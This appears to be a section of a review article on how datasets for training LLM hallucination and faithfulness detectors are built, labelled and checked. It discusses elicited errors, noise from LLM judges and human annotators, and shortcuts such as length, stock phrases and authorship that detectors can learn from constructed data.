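
### Withholding the evidence

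If a model rarely errs, a developer can make its task harder. Rykov and colleagues built their dataset, PsiloQA, by hiding the source:

1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of varying difficulty, with answers.
2. Another model answers each question without seeing the passage. The researchers used 24 models in all.
3. GPT-4o compares this answer with its own and with the passage, and marks the words that don't agree.
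4. Automatic filters discard refusals, matters of opinion and questions that make no sense without the passage.

The training set contains 63,792 examples in 14 languages, a breadth that would be very expensive to get from human annotators.

The answers are fluent and in the models' own words, but the models hadn't seen the passage, so their errors come from guessing rather than misreading. Belikova and Rykov acknowledge that such data over-represent the kind of failure the set-up induces. The supported examples are also unusual because they come from questions a model could answer from memory. Those questions probably concern better-known facts, which a detector might learn to recognise.

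PsiloQA compared well with human-labelled training data in one test. Rykov and colleagues trained one copy of a 307-million-parameter model on the English part of PsiloQA and another on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, then had both mark errors in other datasets. They measured average precision, which summarises precision at every level of recall. On the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a human-labelled collection, the model trained on PsiloQA scored 70.2% and the one trained on RAGTruth scored 46.5%. On a set of biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores were 56.3% and 40.9%. But PsiloQA's English part is more than four times as large, and its answers come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, so the comparison doesn't show whether 5,000 elicited answers would beat 5,000 natural ones.

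*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) keeps a source in the prompt and removes only the evidence needed to answer the question. Its dataset, RAGognize, uses facts from Wikipedia whose references date from after 23 May 2024, too late for the four models that wrote the responses to have learned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns each fact into a question. A program then builds one prompt in which a retrieved passage contains the answer, and another in which the passages are similar but none contains it. For a question about the cost of the Elm Street work, the second prompt might contain articles about other bridges, and a model could wrongly report the cost of one of those.

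About half of the 4,623 prompts can be answered from their passages, so the dataset mixes natural errors with elicited ones. Each of the four models answered every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the errors. Llama-2-7B erred in 43% of its responses when the passage contained the answer and in 71% when it didn't. Unlike PsiloQA, the dataset gives models a chance to misread a passage, and the pairing means the label can't be predicted from the question alone. Its coverage is narrower than PsiloQA's, with one task and four fairly old models.

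LettuceDetect, a detector trained on *RAGTruth*, did badly on RAGognize. Its token-level AUROC was 61.0% there, compared with 95.6% on *RAGTruth*'s questions. A detector that Ridder and colleagues trained on RAGognize scored 93.3% on RAGognize and 90.3% on *RAGTruth*. Newer generators can't fully explain LettuceDetect's drop, because Llama-2-7B wrote responses for both datasets. Missing evidence may well be the bigger change. The two detectors also differ in design, so the training data alone doesn't explain why the second one transferred better.

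### How the data age

Ridder and colleagues also gave the RAGognize test prompts to Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025:

| Responses with an error | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence present | 43.0% | 8.3% |
| Evidence missing | 70.9% | 2.9% |
| All prompts | 57.0% | 5.6% |

Qwen3-4B made about a tenth as many errors as the older Llama-2-7B. At *RAGTruth*'s labeling cost of 50 cents per response, finding each faulty response would cost about 90 cents with Llama-2-7B and $9 with Qwen3-4B. Withholding the evidence no longer produces more errors, because Qwen3-4B usually declines to answer when the passages don't contain the answer. It errs less often without the evidence than with it. Events from mid-2024 are also no longer certain to be unknown to models, since a model released in 2025 may have read about them.

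A detector trained on old outputs will also raise more false alarms for each error it finds. Suppose the detector from Mulakkayala and colleagues kept its recall of 78.5% and still flagged 10% of sound responses. Among 1,000 responses with 56 errors, it would flag 44 of the faulty ones and about 95 of the sound ones, so its precision would fall from 81% to about 32%. This estimate is optimistic if the remaining errors are subtler than the ones the detector learned from.

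Newer models don't always make fewer errors, though. *ReDeEP* used three annotators to label Llama-3-8B's responses to *RAGTruth* prompts. Dubanowska and colleagues list the resulting error rates as 88% for venue descriptions, 52% for answers and 22% for summaries. The average is 54%, compared with 52% for Llama-2-7B on the test prompts. The new annotators may have been stricter, but a dataset may also become outdated faster for some tasks than for others.

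The obvious remedy is to add newer models' responses to the old prompts. *LEMON* (2026) does this for *RAGTruth* with Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and uses the larger Qwen2.5-32B as the annotator. Most of its labeling errors mark supported text as unsupported. Human labels for newer models' responses have been slower to appear. *CORTEX* (2026) still describes *RAGTruth* as the only public collection of answers based on retrieved documents with human error labels fine enough to test detectors token by token, and the responses in *RAGTruth* come from models released in 2023.

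## How the labels are assigned and checked

The label on a training example can come from the way someone constructed the example, from one or more LLM judges, or from human annotators. Each of these can produce wrong labels, as some invented examples based on the Elm Street item show:

| Source of the label | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | The edit leaves the claim true | A model told to insert an error changes "eight months" to "two-thirds of a year". |
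| Construction | The "faithful" original already contains an error | A summary that calls Ortiz "the city's chief engineer" enters the data as a supported example. |
| LLM judge | The judge shares the generator's blind spot | A model writes that the council approved $4 million for the work, and a related model accepts the claim. |
| Human annotator | The annotator misses one phrase | A long and otherwise accurate answer mentions "the century-old bridge". |

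### How much a filter helps

Developers often run constructed errors through a filter, usually an LLM judge, to remove the failed ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model tries to insert errors into 1,000 supported claims and succeeds 90% of the time. The filter keeps 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Really unsupported | 900 | 855 |
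| Still supported, so mislabelled | 100 | 20 |
| Share mislabelled | 10% | 2.3% |

In general, if a share s of the insertions succeed and the filter keeps a share a of the successes and b of the failures, the share of wrong labels that remains is

(1 − s)b / [sa + (1 − s)b]

The result depends heavily on b. If the judge misses the same kinds of errors as the generator and keeps 80% of the failures, 8.6% of the remaining labels are wrong, so the filter achieves very little. The result also depends on s. If only half the insertions succeed, the original filter leaves 17% of the labels wrong.

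The filter also discards 45 real errors, probably the subtle ones that are most useful for training a detector. It doesn't remove errors from the supported examples either. If the developer adds 875 of those and 10% contain an unnoticed error, about 6% of the whole dataset is mislabelled, even though almost all the negatives are labelled correctly. The true rate may be higher than 10%. When GPT-4 rewrote chatbot responses to make them faithful, about half the results still contained errors.

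### LLM judges and panels

A judge's labels depend on what the prompt asks. A judge looking for false statements could accept the claim that the Elm Street bridge opened in 1931, while one looking for support in the news item should reject it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this with 900 answers to general questions, where the aim was to find false answers. Judges prompted to look for support in a short reference answer tended to flag true additions. Prompting for factual correctness brought the labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of judge and answering model. When labelling data for a faithfulness detector, the risk is the reverse, because a judge asked only to find "hallucinations" may accept details that are true but unsupported.

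Even when asked the right question, a judge can err mostly in one direction. The judge behind *LEMON* flagged too much, while FLAN-PaLM missed errors. The only way to detect such a bias is to check some of the labels by hand.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can be very poor at catching a related model's mistakes. On their dataset, TRIVIA+, an LLM judge's labels agreed with the human labels 74.9% of the time, while calling every answer supported would have achieved 65%. They scored several detectors against both sets of labels. An LLM prompted with a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.929 against the judge's labels but 0.692 against the human ones, so it agreed with most of the judge's mistakes. The gap was much smaller for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B (0.708 and 0.663). The judge was very likely the same model as the prompted detector, since the judge's accuracy is identical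 to that of the detector without worked examples.

Using several models should reduce this problem, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, used three models to label 1.5 million pairs of a medical claim and the title and abstract of an article:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes two claims for each of a million articles, one that the article should support and one that it should refute.
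2. A search system finds the ten most relevant articles for each claim, which gives about 20 million pairs.
3. GPT-4o-mini scores each pair from −2 (the article clearly contradicts the claim) to +2 (it clearly supports the claim), with 0 for articles that don't settle the matter.
4. The researchers select claims whose articles received a mixture of supporting, contradicting and neutral scores. Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini score those pairs as well.
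5. A pair enters the dataset if two models give the same score and the third is no more than one point away. The repeated score becomes the label.

The label does not depend on what GPT-4o-mini was meant to write in the first step, so a failed attempt at a refuted claim does not cause a wrong label. Scores of +2, +2 and +1 give a label of +2, while +2, +2 and 0 lead to rejection. Scores of +1, +1 and 0 give a label of +1, even though one of the three models rated the claim as unsupported. Someone who wants yes-or-no labels should probably drop such pairs.

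Three annotators with biomedical training scored 100 of the pairs separately and then agreed on a joint score for each. The dataset's label matched the joint score in 74 pairs, while the annotators' initial scores matched it in 54, 57 and 69. When only the direction was compared (contradiction, neutral or support), the dataset's label matched in 87 pairs.

It is less clear that the voting helped, because Llama-3.3-70B alone matched the joint score in 73 of the 100 pairs. But all 100 had already passed the consensus rule, so the three models could not differ much. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample doesn't show whether their rule is the best one.

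Training on this data raised the average accuracy of two 3-billion-parameter detectors on five biomedical test sets from 51% to about 73%, level with GPT-5. Two annotators then reviewed 100 apparent mistakes by each model. They decided that the model's answer was defensible or the claim was badly written in 68 cases for one model and 71 for the other. The annotators could see the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them, but the test labels clearly had problems too.

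### Human annotators

Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds for TRIVIA+, whose sources are often very long. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and there were only two possible labels, two agreeing annotators would be right about 92% of the time, so annotators probably tend to mislabel the same examples. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

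To get better labels, the researchers collected several votes on each sentence. In the first round, two annotators labelled each example, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. For the second round, which covered two thirds of the data, they used the Dawid–Skene model to identify and remove the weakest annotators, then collected three votes per example. The model estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreements and disagreements. A majority vote of three independent annotators who are each right 77% of the time is still right only about 87% of the time. The "clean" labels in TRIVIA+ are probably somewhat more accurate than that, but they must still contain a fair number of errors.

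Under a common rule, an answer counts as unsupported if any of its sentences is unsupported. This turns small error rates per sentence into large ones per answer. If annotators wrongly flagged 5% of supported sentences, and these errors were independent from sentence to sentence, they would flag about 40% of fully supported ten-sentence answers.

*RAGTruth*'s labels miss errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that re-annotating 408 responses raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. The two original annotators of each response agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an error and 78.8% of the time on which passages to mark, but two people can agree because both overlooked the same phrase.

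Yu and colleagues then rechecked the whole test split. An LLM disagreed with the original label in 1,546 cases, about 58% of the data, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. After the review, there were 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as before. The researchers kept the remaining labels after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correct.

Detectors may have learned to overlook errors because the original annotations left them unmarked. LettuceDetect, which was trained on those annotations, found only 23% of the faulty responses among the 408, although 92% of the responses it flagged were faulty. But a commercial detector from Vectara found only 27%. The new annotators may simply have applied a stricter standard, which would also explain part of the tenfold increase in marked passages.

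For some examples there is no clearly correct label. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for problems in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Four LLMs checked every example, and three LLM judges examined the reasoning wherever a model disagreed with the human label. This left 344 suspicious examples, which the researchers reviewed by hand:

| Outcome of the review | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
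| --- | --- | --- |
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The LLM was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The first two figures are minimums because nobody reviewed the other 1,405 examples. Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported", so these annotators were more often too strict than too lenient.

Seo and colleagues give an ambiguous example in which the right answer depends on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. They also treat a claim as ambiguous if it gives a person's full name and the source doesn't. In a similar case, where an answer refers to "Pete Docter, the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar" and the article mentions only "Docter", the TRIVIA+ guidelines require annotators to mark the sentence as not mentioned. A detector trained on both kinds of data would learn from conflicting labels, even if every annotator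 followed the instructions.

A developer can drop ambiguous examples and those that depend on outside knowledge from training, or give them their own labels. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses a separate label for each kind in labeling 2,044 sentences from summaries. Current detectors had particular trouble with both kinds.

### What wrong labels do to a detector

To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on TRIVIA+ with the human labels and with four noisier versions of them. One version used the LLM judge's labels. Two used votes from annotators who had disagreed with the final label, either all the dissenting votes of selected annotators or dissenting votes picked at random. The last flipped labels at random. All five detectors faced the same test set with human labels:

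| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Selected annotators' dissenting votes | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Random dissenting votes | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

In their analysis of these results, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between random noise and sample-dependent noise, meaning wrong labels that cluster on certain examples, typically the hard ones. In their introduction, however, they blame sample-dependent noise and contrast it with random noise. The numbers fit the analysis better, since random flips led to the lowest F1 of all but also to the highest accuracy, above even that of the human labels.

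The overall effect is also uncertain. A drop of 0.02 to 0.03 in F1 is small for a test set of 645 responses, although all four noisy versions scored lower. The researchers picked each threshold to maximise F1 on the test set, which may have hidden some of the damage. They also put the noise at 15% in every version, but a judge that is right 74.9% of the time gets about 25% of its labels wrong. If the judge was as inaccurate on the training examples, its labels were the noisiest of the four versions but lowered F1 the least.

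An older experiment gives clearer evidence that detectors learn their annotators' mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had experts review those where a group of LLMs disagreed with the existing label. They found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. A dialogue dataset had the highest error rate, and the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated had the second highest, at 17%.

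The researchers had also fine-tuned a DeBERTa model on other examples from these datasets, using the original labels. Its AUROC was 0.84 on the original test labels but 0.80 on the corrected ones. The AUROC of GPT-4, which they had not fine-tuned, rose from 0.81 to 0.93. Some of GPT-4's gain comes from the method itself, because GPT-4 was in the group of LLMs and the experts could change a label only to match the group's answer. DeBERTa's loss is more informative, because it means that the model had been scored as correct for reproducing wrong labels.

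Nahum and colleagues then tried to repair the training data without human help. They either removed or flipped the labels that the LLMs confidently disagreed with, which improved the fine-tuned detectors by up to 4%. Flipping worked better than removal when the LLMs were very confident, probably because it kept more data. Doing the same to randomly chosen examples didn't help.

### FaithLens: filtering labels and explanations

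Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, applied much heavier filtering. Their detector has 8 billion parameters and explains its verdicts, so its training examples need good explanations as well as correct labels. They started with the 52,268 examples that Lei and colleagues had used, and set aside the 16,714 multi-step ones for a later stage. For the other 35,554, which come from ANLI and the two *MiniCheck* procedures, the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote out its reasoning, a short explanation and its own verdict. Three filters followed:

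| Filter | An example stays if | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label correctness | DeepSeek's verdict matches the existing label | 14,258 | 21,296 |
| Explanation quality | The explanation makes a smaller model more confident in the correct label | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| Diversity | The example helps the smaller model with at least half of a varied set of ten others | 5,004 | 11,929 |

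The first filter removed 40% of the data. DeepSeek did well on human-labelled test sets, so its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain this. Many of the existing labels were probably wrong or debatable. That would fit the human checks of the *MiniCheck* data, which found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But the filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard example that DeepSeek got wrong, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep too many easy examples.

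The other two filters use perplexity, which for a one-token label is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model, is given the source, the claim and DeepSeek's reasoning, and assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8. The perplexity is 1.25. If adding the explanation raises the probability to 0.9, the perplexity falls to 1.11 and the example stays in the dataset.

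For the diversity filter, the researchers grouped the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each. They placed each candidate in the prompt as a worked example and checked whether this lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least five of the ten. This measures how widely useful a candidate is but doesn't directly ensure diversity, because two near-copies of a useful example would both pass.

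After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on what remained, Si and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on the 16,714 examples they had set aside. They used GRPO, the method behind HDM-4B-RL, with a reward made up of three parts:

R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

R_pred is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required form. R_exp is 1 if an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B reaches the correct verdict after reading the source, the claim and the explanation. This rewards explanations that a weaker model can follow, though an explanation that only states the right verdict might also earn the point. The researchers didn't filter the examples for this stage, so where an original label is wrong, the reward favours the wrong verdict.

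FaithLens was tested on the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, a set of claims that each require several facts, using versions that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. Its average macro-F1 was 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2, 84.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 80.7% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. With about 1,200 examples, the lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to be strong evidence that FaithLens is more accurate, but running it on them cost 10 cents, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

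The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The last column is a rating of the explanations by GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Version | Average macro-F1 | Explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
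| No reward for explanations | 85.7 | 84.7 |

Removing two thirds of the fine-tuning data improved the detector by about five points. The label filter contributed the most, 2.9 points, but some of that gain may not come from removing wrong labels. The detector is trained to write DeepSeek's reasoning followed by the existing label, so without this filter, thousands of examples would pair reasoning for one verdict with the other label. A detector that outputs only a label would not have this problem and might gain less from the filter.

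## Shortcuts that detectors learn from constructed data

A detector trained on perfectly labeled data can still learn very little about checking claims. As an invented example, suppose 99% of the unsupported claims in a balanced dataset end with a certain phrase, and only 1% of the supported ones do. A detector that looks only for the phrase can reach an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Comparing claims with their sources could lower the loss by at most another 0.056, so training does little to encourage it. Researchers call a feature like this phrase a shortcut.

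### Classifying claims without the source

Developers usually check for shortcuts by training and testing a classifier on the claims alone, without the sources. If the labels depend entirely on the sources, this claim-only baseline should do no better than guessing.

The idea comes from natural language inference. To build datasets such as SNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each of three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that a simple text classifier could correctly label about 67% of SNLI's hypotheses and 53% of MNLI's without seeing the premise, compared with about a third by guessing. Negation and vague wording were strongly associated with particular labels. Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, which may explain the association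 for negation.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a classifier given only the hypotheses clearly beat always choosing the most common label. Word choice and grammaticality both seemed to give labels away. The researchers recommended comparing every new inference model with a version given only the hypotheses.

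A high claim-only score shows that the claims contain clues to their labels, but not that a detector with access to the source relies on those clues. Some clues may also depend on knowledge of the world rather than style. For example, a classifier could reject "Work on the Elm Street bridge will cost $4" because bridge work costs far more than that.

A low score from a claim-only classifier doesn't rule out shortcuts. When a developer pairs a claim with an unrelated source, the clue is the mismatch between them, which the classifier can't detect without the source. When the developer edits the source, the clue may be in the source, like the birthplace "Amritsar, Illinois" in *Faithfulness-QA*. Detecting that kind of clue requires a source-only baseline.

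Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on HaluEval. They fine-tuned a DeBERTa detector on 21,000 examples with the source present. Then they removed the source from the test examples, leaving only the question or prompt and the response. The table gives F1:

| HaluEval task | With the source | Without the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
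| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Half of the examples are hallucinated, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. Chundru and Biswas conclude that their detector reasons from the source. That is plausible for summaries, where its F1 fell almost to the level of flagging everything, but for question answering the detector hardly needed the passage. They suggest that many wrong answers contain implausible names or numbers. ChatGPT's style may also have helped the detector identify the wrong answers.

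The test probably understates how much the responses alone reveal about their labels, because the detector was never trained on examples without a source. A classifier trained on such examples might do better.

The same detector failed on SciFact's scientific claims. Its accuracy of 0.349 and F1 of 0.517 match those of a detector that flags every claim. Shortcuts learned from HaluEval could explain this, but so could the unfamiliar scientific language.

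### Length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how well an answer's length predicts whether it is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets from memory, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The aim was to find false answers rather than unsupported ones. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length.

The table compares three measures of length with two established detection methods. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree in meaning. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activations vary across the samples. Each figure is the AUROC averaged over the three datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt.

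| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Some of this may come from refusals, which the study counts as hallucinations. A refusal is usually longer than an answer such as "Paris", and refusals made up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers on two of the three datasets. But Mistral rarely refused, and length worked about as well for it.

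A labelling method can also create a length shortcut. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L is an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common. If the reference answer is "eight months" and the model writes "Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work on the Elm Street bridge will take eight months", two of the answer's 15 words match. Precision is 2/15, recall is 1, and F1 is 4/17, or about 0.24, so the method labels a correct answer as hallucinated because it is too long.

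When Mistral answered without worked examples, the length of a single answer predicted ROUGE labels with an average AUROC of 0.908, but GPT-4o-mini's labels with an average of only 0.644. A developer who labelled training data with ROUGE would mostly teach a detector to measure length.

Hallucinated responses are also longer in HaluEval. *The Illusion of Progress* presents this as further evidence of a basic link between verbosity and hallucination. A simpler explanation for the question-answering part is that the right answers are often just a name or a date, and the instructions given to ChatGPT allowed the wrong ones to be slightly longer.

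The pattern is reversed in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, notes that its true answers are longer and more hedged than its false ones, which are short and confident. A simple embedding-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.731 on TruthfulQA, which Marín attributes to this difference in style. A detector that had learned from HaluEval to distrust long answers would tend to flag TruthfulQA's true answers.

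### Stock phrases

A language model that writes many errors of the same type may phrase them all alike. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, found an extreme case in their own data. Their dataset is for detecting errors in replies that a model writes after calling a software tool, such as a search engine or database. The tool's output is the source.

One dataset draws on ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 dialogues, and uses those with a complete exchange: a question, a tool call, the tool's output and a reply. Many of the dialogues with a single tool call stopped right after it, so a language model wrote the missing output and reply. These replies became the supported examples.

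To make unsupported examples, the researchers made one defined change at a time, so that they would know where the error was. Suppose a user asks how long the Elm Street work will take and what it will cost. A city database returns "8 months" and "$4 million", and the reply gives both figures. The four types of error might then look like this:

| Type | Unsupported example |
| --- | --- |
| Answer mismatch | The database output now gives the cost as $9 million, but the reply still says $4 million. |
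| Overgeneration | The cost is missing from the database output, but the reply still gives it. |
| Undergeneration | The reply gives the duration but not the cost. |
| Missing tool | The reply ends by offering to book a hotel near the bridge, but the model has no booking tool. |

GPT-OSS-120B made some of the edits, following five worked examples for each type. A program made others, for instance by replacing values in the output with values from other calls to similar tools. For the last type, a language model added a sentence about a tool unavailable in that dialogue. The researchers also collected natural errors from four small models. The finished dataset has 48,741 examples.

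During a quality review, the researchers noticed that 99.0% of the missing-tool examples ended with "Would you like...". A detector could identify this type of error from those three words, without using the list of available tools. Three LLM judges verified the test examples and ten people reviewed 50 each, but checking labels one example at a time would not have revealed the problem, because a label can be correct even when thousands of examples end the same way.

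To repair the data, the researchers replaced the repeated endings with paraphrases. They also added the same kinds of offers to supported examples and gave the model in those examples the tools to carry them out. An offer to book a hotel is now supported only if the model has a booking tool, so the detector has to check which tools the model has.

Reply length also leaked the label, because overgeneration examples had unusually long replies and undergeneration examples had unusually short ones. (Removing a value from the tool's output doesn't lengthen the reply. The paper also describes adding an unsupported sentence to the reply, which would lengthen it, but lists this under undergeneration, apparently by mistake.) The fix was to create matching supported examples with exactly the same replies. When a reply included unsupported content, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B added the missing support to the tool's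 output. When a reply left something out, the model trimmed the tool's output and the user's request to fit the reply. For example, "The work will take eight months" is a complete reply if the user asked only about the duration.

The researchers also replaced curly quotation marks, non-breaking hyphens and similar characters with plain ones throughout. This may have removed another clue, because language models differ in how often they use these characters, and a detector could have used them to spot edited text.

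Ivanov and colleagues say that the final dataset is free of the phrase shortcut, but their results table has no claim-only baseline that could confirm this. Such a baseline would be useful because ModernBERT-base, a small model they fine-tuned on the dataset, reached an average F1 of 94.6% for judging whole replies, compared with 65.9% for the best prompted model and 72.0% for the best detector trained on other data. Much of the gap may come from learning the dataset's rules, such as when an offer of further help counts as an error, but leftover clues could also explain some of it.

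### Wording

The words in an answer can also give away its label, but the most striking figure for this is misleading. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report that a score based on wording alone reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. It represents each answer by the words it contains, giving rare words more weight (a method called TF-IDF), and then measures how similar the wrong answer is to the right one:

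s = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(right answer))

The formula requires the right answer, which a detector doesn't have. As written, it also gives the right and wrong answers the same score. If the right answer is "$4 million" and the wrong one is "Eight months", they share no words, so the score is 0 whichever answer is being checked. In practice, Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have compared each answer with the right one. Every right answer would then be compared with itself and get a perfect score, so an AUROC of 0.98 would show little more than that wrong answers are worded differently from right ones.

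They defend the comparison by saying that HaluEval puts both answers into the same prompt, where a detection method can compare them. But whether a detector sees both answers together depends on how the developer uses the data, and Chundru and Biswas gave their detector one answer at a time.

Most of the study tests methods that look for signs of hallucination in a language model's activations or output probabilities, rather than detectors that compare a claim with a source. One of these methods, DRIFT, is a small classifier that reads activations. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when a model wrote its own answers. Most of its success therefore seems to depend on how the HaluEval answers were made, though a model's own errors may also be harder to detect. Another activation classifier, SAPLMA, scored only 0.54 on the ready-made answers, so not every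 method picks up the clues that DRIFT used.

The study's main positive result is also uncertain. DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as a set of freely written answers labelled by an LLM judge. Marín groups HaluBench with HaluEval, as a benchmark whose false answers were written by a model prompted to do so. If Marín is right, the 0.91 may partly reflect the same kind of clues. The wording score for HaluBench can't show whether it does, because the paper gives it as 0.77 in the results table and about 0.50 in one of the figures.

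Marín provides better evidence that HaluEval's wording reveals the labels. For the question-answering part, Marín compared the embeddings of each question and a single answer, without using the passage or the right answer. This similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.748 for an NLI model.

Marín then built a set of 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. A non-expert answered them from memory, and Marín paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote plausible wrong answers to the same questions. The table shows how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the wrong one, and how similar the two answers were. Each range covers four embedding models.

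| Author of the wrong answers | Right answer closer to the question | Similarity of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, for HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to be wrong | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| A person, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |

Marín concludes that a method scoring 95% on HaluEval is probably detecting traces of the instruction to write something false. The Claude results don't fit this explanation well, because Claude had a similar instruction and its wrong answers were about as hard to pick out as the person's. The problem may be specific to HaluEval, where the right and wrong answers are much less alike, rather than common to all prompted errors. However, one person wrote all the human answers, so they may not be typical.

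### Authorship

In many constructed datasets, people wrote the supported text and a language model wrote the unsupported text. A detector can then get the labels right by recognising machine-written text. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 12,013 news items in English, Russian and Kazakh. The unaltered items are articles from news sites, and language models wrote all the altered ones.

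The researchers trained two multilingual models, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, to flag the altered articles. The detectors received only the text of each article, without a source.

To separate authorship from truth, the researchers tested the detectors on Russian text that included the two combinations missing from the training data. One was a set of 290 false stories that had circulated publicly and that professional fact-checkers had debunked. Of these, 225 were originally in Russian and 65 were translations from Kazakh. The other was a set of faithful rewrites of 290 true articles by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the same model that had written the false Russian articles. Each cell shows the share of texts flagged by ReMBERT, then by mDeBERTa:

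| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people | 35.2% / 22.1% | 100% / 96.2% |
| Written by a model | 100% / 58.6% | 98.6% / 89.3% |

ReMBERT flagged every faithful rewrite, so it could not distinguish true from false machine-written text. mDeBERTa did better, but its flag rate was still 36.5 percentage points higher for rewritten true articles than for the originals. Gemini may have introduced some errors into the rewrites despite its instructions, but that is unlikely to explain ReMBERT's 100% flag rate.

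Both detectors also flagged far more false stories than true articles among the texts written by people. Aristombayeva and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors respond to truth as well as authorship. That is possible, but the researchers acknowledge that the false stories also came from different places than the news articles and were written in a different style. A detector with no source to check a text against has little besides such differences to use.

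This kind of shortcut is especially harmful in a faithfulness detector, because a language model wrote everything the detector checks. A detector that behaved like ReMBERT would flag every output, including the faithful ones. The figures don't carry over to faithfulness detectors, which can compare the text with a source instead of relying on its style. But having the source may not remove the problem. The detector trained by Zhang, Gangal and colleagues had the source and still did worse when GPT-4 had rewritten only the unsupported chatbot responses.

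### When a clue goes unused

A clue does no harm if the detector doesn't learn to use it. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested whether this was the case with GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models to reason. Each question shows a real document with part of the text hidden. The hidden text is the right option, and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so authorship again predicts the label.

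Xin first checked whether surface features alone could distinguish correct options from wrong ones. A classifier using five such features, including the share of rare words and the variation in word length, had an AUROC of 0.562 on 315,499 options, barely better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.584 for mathematics, 0.583 for science and 0.416 for code. In all ten code questions that Xin examined, the wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as ">" instead of "<".

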